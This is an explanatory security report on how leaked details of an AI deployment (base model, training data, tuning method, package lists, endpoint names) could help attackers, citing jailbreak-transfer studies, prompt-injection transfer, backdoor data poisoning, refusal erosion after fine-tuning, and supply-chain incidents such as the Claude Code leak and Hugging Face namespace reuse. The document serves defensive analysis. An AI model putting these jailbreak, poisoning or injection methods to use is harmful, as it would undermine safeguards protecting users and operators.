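PGP depends less on the choice of base model. It often succeeded more than 60% of the time even when the attacker had searched on the wrong base, though the right one usually worked better. Some substitutes did much worse than others, and attacks developed on Llama-2-13B averaged only about 37% success on models tuned from other bases.

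Tan and colleagues think tuned models inherit these weaknesses because tuning preserves much of the original model's internal representation. To support this, they trained simple classifiers on Llama-2-7B's internal activity. The classifiers predicted with about 75% accuracy whether a jailbreak would work on a tuned version that was not used to train them.

All eight base models date from 2023 or 2024, and the main tests had no guardrail in front of the model. In a further test on two 70-billion-parameter models, PGP succeeded 52% to 64% of the time. The researchers tuned those two only with a light method that leaves the base weights frozen, so the result may not apply to large models tuned more heavily.

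### When tuning removes the weakness

Prompt injection can carry over in the same way. In *Antares-Smaug*, Khan and P (2026) attacked Laya, a small open-weight model that chooses from a list of options instead of writing text. They compared the released model with a version they had tuned on 2,818 examples, 109 of which contained injections. One family of injections made the released model pick the attacker's option in 49.6% of the cases it had previously answered correctly. The rate for the tuned version was 24.1%.

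The tuning roughly halved the success rate but didn't change which attacks worked best. Khan and P tested nine families of attack that aimed for a particular wrong answer, and the nine ranked in the same order on both models. An attacker could therefore have used the released model to choose an attack for the tuned one.

Two other tuned versions of Laya show how much this depends on the training data. After the researchers added examples in other languages, the attack family that had worked best on the released model dropped to fifth, and its success rate fell from 62.5% to 15.1%. When they instead added 761 examples containing injections, eight of the nine families succeeded less than 4% of the time. These tests used synthetic data and one small model, so the exact rates may not apply to a chat assistant.

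*Snare* (2026) reports almost no transfer in either direction between base models and versions with an added adapter, a small set of extra weights. The adapter was a defence, trained to disrupt automated searches for jailbreaks. Ordinary tuning for a task has no such aim, so the result does not necessarily contradict Tan and colleagues. Knowing that the bank used Larkspur-8B would therefore be less useful to an attacker if the bank had also trained its model against attacks.

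### What a leak adds to fingerprinting

An attacker who can talk to the assistant may not need to know its base model. Hofer and colleagues tested prompt injections on Qwen3-4B. GCG, which had access to the model's weights, succeeded 24.1% of the time, while their own method, which reads only the model's responses, succeeded 45.2% of the time. The injections they developed on small open-weight models did not transfer to GPT-5, so a freely available model may be a poor stand-in for a leading commercial one.

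Some attacks also work on many unrelated models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 44 attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. These attacks worked 44% to 81% of the time when the organisers tried them on the other models. Attacks that had succeeded against weaker models mostly transferred only to other weak models. An attacker who can already break a strong model may gain little from learning which model the bank uses.

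Fingerprinting can suggest a model family, and a leak confirms it and gives the exact version. An attacker can sometimes do without this information by trying several candidate models. PGP takes about three minutes to produce one jailbreak prompt, so covering eight possible base models would take about 24 minutes, plus some preparation. The leaked name is more valuable if the bank closes accounts after a few blocked messages, because the attacker then can't test all eight without risking the account.

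If the base were a closed model, its name would not give an attacker the weights, but they could still pay to use the model or train an imitation on its answers. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites work on older language models in which such copies shared weaknesses with the originals. Fingerprinting reveals much less about how the bank tuned the model or what data it used, so a leak of those details would add more to what an attacker could already learn.

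### The tuning method and the adapter

Many operators tune models with LoRA, which freezes the base weights and trains a small adapter. For one matrix of weights W, the tuned model uses

W′ = W + BA,

where B and A are much smaller matrices that training adjusts. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the adapter has a rank of 16, B and A together contain 131,072 numbers, or about 0.8% as many as W.

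Tan and colleagues found that models tuned this way were about as likely to keep their parent's weaknesses as models in which training changed every weight. On models tuned for general instructions, PGP averaged 77.0% with LoRA and 75.1% with full tuning. Further training on human preferences reduced the average to 66.9%. The learning rate and the number of passes through the data made little difference in a test on Llama-2-7B. An attacker who used PGP would therefore gain little from a leaked training recipe.

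The fine-tuning method may reveal more about whether a model has memorised its tuning data. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) reports that models tuned with LoRA are highly resistant to data extraction, even under a relaxed definition of memorisation. If the bank used LoRA, an attacker who learned this from the leak might decide not to try extracting customer chats.

A copy of the adapter is far more useful to an attacker than the name of the fine-tuning method. Anyone who has the adapter can add it to the public base and rebuild the bank's tuned model, which gives them white-box knowledge of that model. The GCG results show roughly how much this helps. GCG succeeded 49.8% of the time when the attacker had the tuned model and 21.9% when they had only its base.

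### The dataset and the risk of poisoning

An attacker who knows where training data comes from may be able to change it before the next training run. This is called data poisoning. It can create a backdoor, meaning that the model misbehaves when a message contains a particular trigger and otherwise acts normally.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many poisoned documents a backdoor needs. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger. It worked at every model size with 250 documents, but the researchers saw no success with 100.

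The larger models needed no more poisoned documents than the smaller ones, although they trained on over 20 times as much clean data. For the largest, the planted share was

(250 × 1,680 tokens) / 260 billion tokens ≈ 0.00016%.

An attacker has a much easier task if they need a fixed number of documents rather than a fixed share of the data. Knowing the source of the data helps them decide where to put those documents. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. But many attackers would guess that a large model had trained on Wikipedia, so a leak would help them more if it named a small, obscure dataset that outsiders can edit.

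The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the stage the bank controls. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a backdoor that made it answer harmful requests when the trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They got a similar result with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they tuned through OpenAI's public service.

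The researchers put the poisoned examples directly into the training data. An outsider would have to get them onto a public site and past any filters, which is the hardest part of a real attack. The backdoors in the 72 models might also not survive the safety training that developers normally add later. The researchers didn't test this, but in a separate experiment, continued training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor.

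Because the bank tunes its model on customer chats, any customer can write messages that may end up in the next training set. But a customer controls only one side of the conversation, and the backdoor in the fine-tuning experiments needed harmful answers as well as triggers. An outsider would have to get the assistant to write such answers, and the bank would have to keep them in the training data. A contractor who prepares the chats could change both sides. Souly and colleagues raise the risk that attackers could infiltrate data contractors, but note that researchers have studied it less than the risk to public websites.

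An attacker can't use a leak to poison a model that has already finished training, so the name of the dataset is useless for poisoning if the bank tunes its model only once.

### What the model may have memorised

An attacker can also learn from the dataset's name what private information to look for. According to Zhao and colleagues, models are more likely to memorise rare or unusually formatted text, and distinctive patterns such as email addresses and phone numbers are particularly easy to extract. The bank's old chats probably contain many of both.

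*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) summarises earlier findings that memorisation rises with model size, the number of times an example appears and the amount of context in the prompt. A leaked sample of the chats could supply some of that context, but the dataset's name would not. The LoRA result also suggests that some tuned models will leak less.

Fine-tuning can also bring out text that the base model memorised during its original training. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that GPT-4o reproduced long passages from copyrighted books after fine-tuning, while the ordinary version retold the plot in different words.

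The paper reports that models can reproduce up to 85–90% of a book this way. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that this measure counts matches of only five words, while the usual standard for extraction is at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The original researchers also prompted the models with detailed summaries that could contain some of the book's wording, and collected 100 answers for each excerpt. Short matches could easily arise by chance under those conditions.

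Cooper accepts that tuning can reveal memorised text and that the longest passages, some of them hundreds of words, are genuine, but disputes the amount claimed. Text revealed this way matters less to the bank than memorised chats, because it comes from the base model's training and not from the bank's customers. An attacker who wanted it could tune their own copy of Larkspur-8B without using the bank's assistant.

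### The training purpose and weakened refusals

If an attacker learns that the bank trained its model for customer service, they might suspect that the training also weakened its refusals. Training can do this even when the data is harmless. *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes using LoRA to tune Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems. Both became substantially less safe, though tuning on harmful examples reduced safety more.

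Tan and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the same set of maths problems, yet the models still refused nearly all plain harmful requests. They used different models, and they went through the data only once with a small learning rate. Either difference might explain the conflict.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) lists several explanations researchers have proposed for why models refuse less after fine-tuning, including a few unusual training examples, aggressive training settings and the mathematical shape of the training problem. Its own explanation is that tuning disrupts the mechanism that turns safety training into a refusal. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that, after harmless tuning, models that process sound refused less often but could still detect harmful requests, which is compatible with that explanation.

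The dataset's contents may therefore reveal more than its stated purpose. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) studies when training a model to answer harmless requests it used to refuse also makes it answer harmful ones. Suppose the bank's assistant used to refuse innocent questions about fraud, and the bank trained it to answer them. An attacker who had read the training examples might then try a harmful question about fraud, though anyone with access to the assistant could try one without seeing the examples.

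Knowing what a model was tuned for did not help jailbreaks transfer to it from its base model. PGP learns from other tuned versions of the same base, so Tan and colleagues tested whether including one with a purpose similar to the target's helped. Against a target tuned on coding, PGP succeeded 72% of the time when those versions included another coding model and 76% when they did not.

The range of the training data also doesn't reliably show where a tuned model is weak. Injections against Khan and P's main tuned version succeeded 52.0% of the time on texts in other languages, compared with 30.4% on familiar tasks. But the rate was only 12.7% on a set of labels that the model hadn't seen in training, so an attacker couldn't assume that unfamiliar material is always easier to exploit.

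### Ranking the details in the bank's model row

None of these studies gave attackers the four details separately and compared the results, so the order below is based on reasoning. The last column shows which parts of it are supported by measurements.

| Rank | Detail | What it changes for an attacker | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Base model and version | They can search for jailbreaks on a private copy | Measured: about 12 points with GCG. Reasoning: less if they can already guess the base |
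| 2 | Dataset and source | They know which data to poison and which private information to look for | Measured: 250 documents can be enough. Reasoning: the name helps only if they can reach the data before the next training run |
| 3 | Training purpose | They know which refusals to test first | Measured: no benefit for jailbreak transfer in one test. Reasoning: using the assistant reveals most of it |
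| 4 | Tuning method | They can better judge whether extracting training data is worth trying | Measured: little effect on jailbreak transfer. Reasoning: the method rarely suggests a new attack |

The base model's identity ranks first because an attacker can use it immediately, without waiting for the bank to retrain. The order might differ for other operators. If a company retrained its model every week on posts from a public forum, the forum's name could be the most dangerous detail in the row. A leaked adapter file would rank first for any operator with an open-weight base.

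## How have leaked names, endpoints and package lists been used in attacks?

The last two rows of the bank's table are its package list and the name of its test endpoint. To exploit either one, an attacker also needs something else, such as a build tool that fetches the wrong package or a login that works on the test server. Two chains of events in spring 2026 involved such details. One began with a packaging mistake at Anthropic, and the other with an attack on a free tool used by one of the AI industry's data suppliers.

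### What the Claude Code leak exposed

Anthropic distributes Claude Code through npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. On 31 March 2026, it released version 2.1.88 with a 59.8 MB source map, a debugging file that links compressed program code to the developers' original. According to the security firm Zscaler (2026), Anthropic's build software creates source maps by default, and the packaging settings did not exclude them. The map pointed to a ZIP file of the original code on Anthropic's cloud storage, where anyone could download it.

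Security researcher Chaofan Shou announced the discovery on X, and copies spread within hours. The Hacker News reported that one copy on GitHub had passed 84,000 stars and 82,000 forks. Anthropic sent copyright notices about some copies. It called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and said it involved no sensitive customer data or credentials.

The code ran to more than 512,000 lines. It included system prompts, the logic that decides which actions need the user's permission, switches for unreleased features and the names of internal packages. It did not include model weights.

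Some of this was already public. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* quotes a commenter who says anyone could already read the prompts in the released program and the rest of the code in compressed form. But Tianzhou (2026) says in *The 65 Open Source Packages That Power Claude Code* that Anthropic removes internal features when it builds the public version, so the leaked originals contained code that customers never received. The originals also included the developers' comments and variable names, which make a program much easier to follow.

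The code also revealed suppliers. Tianzhou counted 65 outside packages and found that Anthropic was replacing Statsig, a service for switching features on and off, after OpenAI bought it. An attacker could use such a list to look for a weaker company to break into first.

### Who registered the package names?

In dependency confusion, a build tool installs an attacker's public package instead of a private one with the same name. The bank keeps `bank-ledger-client` in a private registry. A leak supplies that name, but the attack works only if the name is free in the public registry and the bank's build tool also searches there. The tool may then install the attacker's package, for example because that copy has a higher version number. Many packages can run code during installation, so the attacker may control the build machine before anyone uses the package.

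The Claude Code leak also put people who tried to compile the leaked code at risk. According to PiunikaWeb, a technology news site, Anthropic had never published the code's internal packages on npm. Anyone compiling the code would therefore get an error about missing packages, and some might install whatever npm offered under those names.

An account called pacifier136 had registered five of the names. In an update on 3 April, The Hacker News wrote that Anthropic itself appeared to have reserved all five to keep attackers from using them. Clément Dumas, a security researcher, had said the packages were empty but warned that their owner could add malicious code later, and he had asked npm to remove them. PiunikaWeb, which reported on two of the five, said the account used a disposable email address and described the registrations as an apparent supply-chain attack.

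Package records support the later account. DepScope's *color-diff-napi* (2026), an entry in an index of public packages, shows a single version, published at 15:09 UTC on the day of the leak, with a note that the name is reserved. DepScope's *modifiers-napi* (2026) shows the same note and a publication time 20 seconds later. Both packages have 13 maintainers, as does the official product in DepScope's *@anthropic-ai/claude-code* (2025). A lone opportunist would be unlikely to list that many. But the entries don't identify the maintainers, and a stranger may have registered the names before Anthropic took them over soon afterwards.

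Neither of these two packages ever received a malicious update, whoever registered them. The index recorded 2,037 downloads of `color-diff-napi` in a week. Automated scanners probably made some of those downloads, but a hostile owner could have reached many of the machines behind the rest.

Other people have published hostile packages under names that sound internal to Anthropic. OSV's *MAL-2026-4479* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws and malicious packages, describes `anthropic-shared-logger`, which sent details of the installer's computer to an outside address. A month later, OSV's *MAL-2026-6551* (2026) recorded `anthropic-internal-tools`, which also collected cloud credentials. The publishers labelled both packages proofs of concept, but the second sent real credentials to a third party. Neither name is among the five from the leak, and both are generic enough to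 guess. OSV identifies no victims. These cases show that people attempt this attack on AI companies, but they are not evidence that the leak helped.

### Fake copies of the leaked code

The leak helped criminals spread malware, although they didn't need anything in the code. Zscaler found a GitHub repository that claimed to offer the leaked program with "unlocked" enterprise features and no message limits. The repository appeared near the top of the results in Google searches for the leak. The download installed Vidar, an infostealer, and GhostSocks, which lets criminals send their internet traffic through the victim's computer.

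Trend Micro's *Claude Code Packaging Error Remains a Lure in an Active Campaign* (2026) counted 533 downloads of the latest malicious file by 7 April. The total was higher, because the attackers had already replaced two earlier files whose counts no longer exist. But some downloaders may never have opened the file, and some may have been security researchers.

The same campaign had been running since February and had imitated more than 25 software brands, so without the leak its operators would probably have used another brand. Fake versions of Claude Code predate the campaign. *Sneaky NPM packages targeting Claude Code* (McCarty, 2025) describes a malicious npm package that had gone through 19 versions since August 2025. But the leak led many more people to search for an unofficial download.

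*FauxCode When Your Reverse-Engineered Claude Code Quietly Routes Through the Attacker*, from the security firm Xygeni, describes working clones of Claude Code that pass a developer's requests through the attacker's server. Xygeni lists these packages separately from the fakes that followed the leak, though real source code might help someone build a clone like this.

### Did the source lead to new flaws?

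Security firms warned that the leaked code would help attackers find and exploit weaknesses. Straiker, quoted by The Hacker News, said attackers could study how Claude Code shortens long conversations and write malicious instructions that survive the process. Zscaler said two known flaws had become far easier to exploit. Neither firm described an attack that had used the code to exploit a weakness.

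One of the two flaws, CVE-2026-21852, was already fixed in the leaked version. According to GitLab (2026), it affects only versions before 2.0.65, and the leak came from 2.1.88. Attackers could study the repaired code for clues about the flaw, but they could exploit that flaw only against people who had not updated.

There is better evidence that source code helps attackers in general. *Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six AI agents could find 132 known flaws in applications, with up to 20 minutes and $5 for each attempt. The agents found the target flaw in 11.11% of attempts when they could only use the running application and in 18.06% when they could also read its source. The gain might be smaller for Claude Code, because attackers already had the compressed code.

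By May, Anthropic had patched another weakness, which ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* (2026) describes as a way to bypass the limits on Claude Code's network connections. The timing alone doesn't show that the people who found it used the leaked source, because researchers had been finding flaws in Claude Code since at least 2025.

### The Axios compromise on the same day

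A separate attack on 31 March caused some confusion, though the attackers didn't need anything in Claude Code. Between 00:21 and 03:29 UTC, npm carried two malicious versions of Axios, a JavaScript library that many programs use to make web requests. These versions gave attackers remote control of a computer. In *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm*, Willison (2026) says the attackers apparently used a leaked npm token to publish under the library's name.

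Sources differ on whether Claude Code users were at risk. InfoQ says Claude Code depends on Axios, so anyone who installed or updated it through npm in those three hours may have received the malware. TechSpot (2026) gives a similar warning. Tianzhou agrees that the code uses Axios, in at least 57 places, but points out that Anthropic packs its libraries into the finished program. An ordinary installation would then not download Axios. Anthropic's own build machines would be at risk instead, if they had fetched the library during the attack.

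Tianzhou's account is more convincing. DepScope's entry for the official package lists no dependencies for version 2.1.179, and its *@anthropic-ai/claude-code* lists none for 2.1.122. But both versions are later than the leak, so they don't show what npm fetched on 31 March. Anyone who installed Claude Code that night had good reason to check their machine.

### From LiteLLM to Claude Mythos Preview

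The second chain began a week before the leak with the compromise of LiteLLM, free software that lets an application use models from many providers through one interface. Helixar (2026) dates the compromise to 24 March. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* attributes it to a group called TeamPCP, and says a different group, Lapsus$, used it to break into Mercor. Lapsus$ allegedly stole about 4 TB of data. Mercor recruits people to help train AI models and handles data for the companies that develop them, so the theft put both its recruits' and its customers' information at risk.

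On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that members of a private Discord group had been using the model since the day of the announcement.

Other outlets give slightly different versions of Bloomberg's story. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), one member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group combined this person's credentials with details from the Mercor breach to find Mythos. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) does not mention Mercor and says the group guessed the model's web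 address from the format of Anthropic's other model addresses.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. It did not say in the statement how the group found the model.

These reports all rely on Bloomberg, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm the account. Bloomberg spoke to one person familiar with the matter and saw documents, screenshots and a live demonstration. The demonstration is strong evidence that the group could use Mythos, but it couldn't show where the group had learned the address. The least supported step in the account is how the group obtained data that Lapsus$ had stolen, which none of the reports explains.

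The group reportedly used Mythos for simple tasks such as building websites and avoided cybersecurity work so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. It first used the model only two weeks after the attack on LiteLLM.

### Would the names have been enough?

The answer depends on what the vendor's system checked. The table compares the reported case with three hypothetical alternatives.

| | Knows how Anthropic names its endpoints | Doesn't know |
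|---|---|---|
| Has the contractor's access | Finds Mythos on the first day, as Bloomberg reported | Would have to try more addresses or learn the right one at work |
| Has no access | Could find the address, but any working login check would refuse the request | Has neither the address nor a way in |

The group probably could not have reached Anthropic's Mythos model with the leaked names alone. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, says the group used the contractor's access to guess where the model was. An address is enough by itself only if the server accepts requests without authentication, as some endpoints of McKinsey's Lilli did.

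The access might have been enough without the names from Mercor, because the group had other ways to learn them. A contractor who evaluates Anthropic's models could have seen the addresses of earlier ones. The leaked Claude Code source, public for a week by then, also contained details of Anthropic's internal API design. The name Mythos was already known because Anthropic had accidentally left documents about the model in a public data store in late March. The Mercor data may still have saved the group some guesses.

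The contractor's access apparently worked on a model that the group had no permission to use. If the vendor's system checked that users were logged in but not which models they could open, anyone on its staff who knew the address for Mythos could have reached it. A leaked name is valuable to an attacker in such a system. Checking permissions for each model would have blocked the group even if it guessed the address correctly.

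### What a version number reveals

Package lists usually include version numbers, which an attacker can compare with public records of known flaws. Someone who obtained the bank's list could check every public package on it this way without sending the bank any requests.

CVE-2026-21852 shows how a leaked package list could help an attacker. GitLab's record lists the flaw as medium severity, at 6.3 out of 10, and classes it as a failure to protect credentials. Zscaler includes it among flaws that an attacker can exploit through a malicious project, so the victim has to open something untrusted. The flaw is present in Claude Code 2.0.64 but not in 2.0.65. If the bank's list contained 2.0.64, an attacker would know that a developer with that version was worth targeting.

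Knowing the type of server identifies its flaws less precisely. If the bank's test endpoint revealed that it ran Ollama, the attacker could look up every flaw reported in Ollama but would need the version to know which ones still applied. Some servers return their version in response to any request, so the attacker can learn it without a leak.

A list can also be out of date. According to a 2025 entry in GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Anthropic-Ai/Claude-Code package*, users with automatic updates had already received the fix. Even when the listed version is current, the bank may not use the part of the package that contains the flaw. As with an agent's approval settings, the list matters less to an attacker who can try every target with little effort.

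### How much do software names help?

Yang and colleagues tested this with 20 of their 132 flaws. In one condition, they disguised each application by removing its product, package and version names. In the other, they restored the names but did not reveal the flaw. Six agents tried each application with and without its source code, for a total of 240 attempts per condition. The agents found the target flaw in 21.25% of attempts on the disguised applications and 40.83% on the named ones.

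That is more than the gain of about 7 points from reading the source code, but the two gains aren't directly comparable. The source-code figure covers all 132 flaws, while this one covers only 20, which the researchers chose to balance earlier successes and failures.

Names helped partly because the models already had information about the software. In 24.2% of attempts on the named applications, the agent referred to past or suspected flaws in that product. With Copyparty, a file-sharing program, success rose from 2 of 12 attempts without the name to all 12 with it. Names could also mislead, as when one agent recognised Gitea, a code-hosting site, and pursued old flaws unrelated to the one it was supposed to find.

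For the bank, the 140 public packages would therefore matter more in this kind of attack than `bank-ledger-client`, which no model would have information about. A leak would probably add less than the experiment suggests, because the researchers also disguised web addresses and other clues that normally let a visitor recognise the software. An attacker who can already identify a program from its login page would learn only the version number from a leak, and the study did not test the effect of that separately.

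### Few documented cases

Attacks that clearly depend on leaked names are rare in the public record. Of the leaks at McKinsey, Apple, Anthropic and Mercor, only Mercor's reportedly exposed names that helped in a later intrusion, and that link rests on Bloomberg's account. The malware that followed the Claude Code leak exploited people's curiosity about the code, not the code's contents. No report on these leaks describes an attacker using a stolen package list to find and exploit an outdated package.

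The true number may be higher. A company's logs can show that someone exploited an old package, but not whether the attacker learned the version from a leak, learned it from the server, or simply tried the same exploit everywhere. Companies also don't disclose every break-in. At least one attacker seems to expect names to be useful, since the tampered Claude Code extension in October collected the names of environment variables without their values.

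## What kinds of weakness does an AI supply chain have, and how are they classified?

An attacker who has learned the name of a model or package may try to change or replace that component so that the operator installs the attacker's version. In the bank's assistant, the attacker could target the model files, training data, packages, tools or written instructions. OWASP, MITRE and NIST publish widely used classifications of these weaknesses, but they disagree about where a leaked configuration belongs.

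### Components an attacker can alter

A model download can contain program code as well as weights. Some older file formats store weights as Python objects, and opening such a file may run code that the file's creator put there. Newer formats such as Safetensors hold only data. The security firm HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could hijack the service that converts models on Hugging Face to Safetensors. According to OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, an attacker could use such a service to put malware into a publicly available model. HiddenLayer's work was a demonstration with no known victims, although OWASP calls it an "actual attack".

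Many models also come with a chat template, a short script that arranges the system prompt and the user's messages in the format the model expects. An attacker who alters the template can add an instruction to every conversation without changing the weights. The bank's stored system prompt would look normal, because the template adds the instruction later. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI04* lists poisoned prompt templates among real-world attack patterns, but a security vendor's list is weaker evidence than a named incident.

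Poisoned datasets act earlier, during training, when the model learns bad behaviour from them. Souly and colleagues demonstrated this on data they controlled. In OWASP's example, an attacker poisons a public dataset so that models tuned on it subtly favour certain companies. OWASP marks several of its other examples as real attacks, but not this one.

In the closest documented case, a demonstration called PoisonGPT, researchers edited a model's weights directly, rather than tampering with its training data, to make it spread misinformation. They then published the model on Hugging Face, whose safety features did not stop them. OWASP warns that inspecting a model's files reveals little about hidden behaviour, and that the description published with a model does not prove where it came from.

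A compromised package runs with the permissions of the program that loads it. OWASP cites an attack in which model developers downloaded a malicious dependency of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, from Python's public package registry. The LiteLLM compromise that preceded the Mercor breach was the same kind of attack. A genuine package can also be dangerous if it has flaws. Attackers are believed to have exploited five flaws in Ray, a program for managing AI computing, on many servers. Checking that a package is authentic would have helped against the PyTorch attack but not against the attack on Ray.

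Agents add tools and skills, which are add-ons made of instructions and scripts. A malicious one can misuse the agent's access and can also mislead the model through its description, which the model reads as guidance. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Security Engineering of OpenClaw*, describe how OpenClaw's skills can lead to commands, file changes and network requests on the owner's machine. The API keys, session tokens and login keys for other computers that the machine stores may also be within reach.

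The best-known case is from September 2025, when a fake connector for the email service Postmark secretly copied users' outgoing emails to an outside address. According to Zealynx's *OWASP ASI04 Explained*, OWASP uses this case as the worked example of an attack on an agent's supply chain. Zealynx also counts at least eight catalogued flaws from 2025 and 2026 in this category. This isn't a count of attacks, because it includes a design flaw in an official software kit.

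An attacker can also alter the written instructions, either in a database of system prompts or in a rules file such as CLAUDE.md. MITRE D3FEND's *Modify AI Agent Configuration* explains that such a change outlasts any single agent and affects every agent that shares the configuration. If developers keep a rules file in a shared code repository, one bad edit could therefore reach all their coding assistants. The closest public case is Lilli, whose prompts CodeWall says its agent could have rewritten.

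### How a model's name can deliver someone else's model

Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, found a weakness in how software refers to models on Hugging Face, which it calls Model Namespace Reuse. Every model there has a two-part name: its author's account and the model's own name. Suppose the bank's software downloads its base model by the name `LarkspurLabs/Larkspur-8B`. The software uses that name to find the files, but the name doesn't prove who put them there.

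If Larkspur Labs deletes its account, Hugging Face lets anyone register the account name. The bank's downloads then fail with a "not found" error. If an attacker registers `LarkspurLabs`, creates a model called `Larkspur-8B` and uploads malicious files, the downloads start working again but fetch the attacker's model. Engineers at the bank who noticed the outage might assume that somebody had fixed it.

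A change of owner can hide the problem. Suppose another company buys Larkspur Labs and moves the model to its own account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so existing software keeps working. The redirect continues even if the old account is later deleted. But if an attacker then registers the old account name and recreates the model, Hugging Face serves the attacker's version instead, and the bank would see no outage or error at any point.

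Only systems that download the model again are exposed, so an assistant running from a copy the bank had already saved would be safe until the next download.

Unit 42 looked for reusable names in three model catalogues and in public code:

| Where | What Unit 42 found | What it tested |
|---|---|---|
| Google Vertex AI | Several models that customers could still deploy although their authors had left Hugging Face | Registered one author's name and ran its own code on the machine hosting the model |
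| Microsoft Azure AI Foundry | Several models of the same kind | Did the same and gained the permissions of the customer's endpoint |
| Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data scientists | Several vulnerable models | Reports no test |
| Open-source projects on GitHub | Thousands of repositories that referred to reusable names, including some popular ones | Reports no test |

On Vertex AI, the researchers reached a container, an isolated environment with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. On Azure, they describe the endpoint's permissions as an initial way into the customer's cloud environment. They removed the malicious code after each test. In their summary, they claim that attackers could run code on thousands of open-source projects, but the tests they describe covered only the two cloud services. The number of repositories is a count of projects that could be affected, whether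 or not anyone has attacked them.

Cloud catalogues make the weakness harder for customers to notice. A green tick on Vertex AI meant Google had verified that the model could be deployed, but it didn't mean that the original author still controlled it. A customer could choose the model from Google's catalogue without ever visiting Hugging Face.

After Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose authors' accounts no longer exist, and it now blocks those models from being deployed. A scan that looks only for missing accounts could still miss a model if an attacker registered the author's old name before the next scan, because the account would exist again. Unit 42 says the risk remains for anyone who fetches models by name alone.

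A leak could help with this attack if the target's code is private. Unit 42 found its open-source examples by searching GitHub, but that search wouldn't reveal which model the bank uses, while a leak of the bank's model row would. The attacker would still need the author's account name to be free, which it isn't while the author keeps the account open. An attacker with no particular victim in mind doesn't need a leak, since they can claim abandoned names and wait for somebody's software to request them.

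### OWASP's lists for setting priorities

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks the risks its contributors consider most serious. The list is meant to help developers, data scientists and security staff decide what to work on first, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

OWASP's codes for these weaknesses depend on the edition of its list. OWASP (2024) published the 2025 edition in November 2024, with Supply Chain as LLM03 and System Prompt Leakage as LLM07. OWASP (2026) published a new edition on 3 August 2026. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that Supply Chain is now LLM04:2026. System Prompt Leakage is now LLM08:2026 and has been renamed Hidden Context Exposure. It now covers everything in the model's input that users aren't meant to see, including tool descriptions and internal documents that the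 application retrieves.

In the 2025 edition, the supply-chain entry covers attacks as well as models that nobody maintains any more, conflicting software licences and unclear privacy policies. One of OWASP's examples is a supplier that changes its terms so that customers' data goes into training unless they object. The bank could suffer a serious leak this way even if nobody attacked it.

Supply Chain fell from third place to fourth, but that is weak evidence that the risk has declined. Excessive Agency, which covers systems with too much freedom to act, rose from sixth to third and pushed Supply Chain down a place. A vote among practitioners makes up three quarters of the ranking, and incident data makes up the rest. For the data, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and could classify 6,639 of them.

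Such databases mainly record flaws in software products, so they may miss a leaked prompt or a careless contractor. Prompt injection came first in the vote, but the incident data alone would have left it out of the top ten. The list's creators think good defences have kept the number of recorded cases low. It may also be low because a successful injection against one company's assistant seldom gets an entry in a public database.

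OWASP released a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. According to Invicti, the LLM list covers a model used as a component of an application, while the agentic list covers a model that acts through tools and keeps information between sessions. The agentic list's supply-chain entry, ASI04, extends LLM03 to parts that an agent loads while running, such as tools, prompts and other agents. The bank's assistant can request transfers, so its developers would need both lists.

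### MITRE ATLAS for describing attacks

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* describes its two main levels as tactics, which are the attacker's goals at each stage of an attack, and techniques, which are ways of achieving those goals. Investigators can use these terms to compare incidents. MITRE (2026) used them to map attacks on OpenClaw and looked for techniques that attackers depend on, since blocking one could stop several attacks.

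ATLAS entry AML.T0069 describes how attackers learn about a model's instructions. MITRE D3FEND's *Discover LLM System Information* explains that they may read a configuration file or question the model. They may want the whole system prompt, characters with a special meaning to the model, or keywords that reveal its functions, and they can use what they learn to write better malicious prompts. PromptRiskDB, a third-party copy of the ATLAS catalogue, lists the technique under the Discovery tactic, which MITRE ATLAS defines as the stage at which an attacker tries to "figure out your AI environment".

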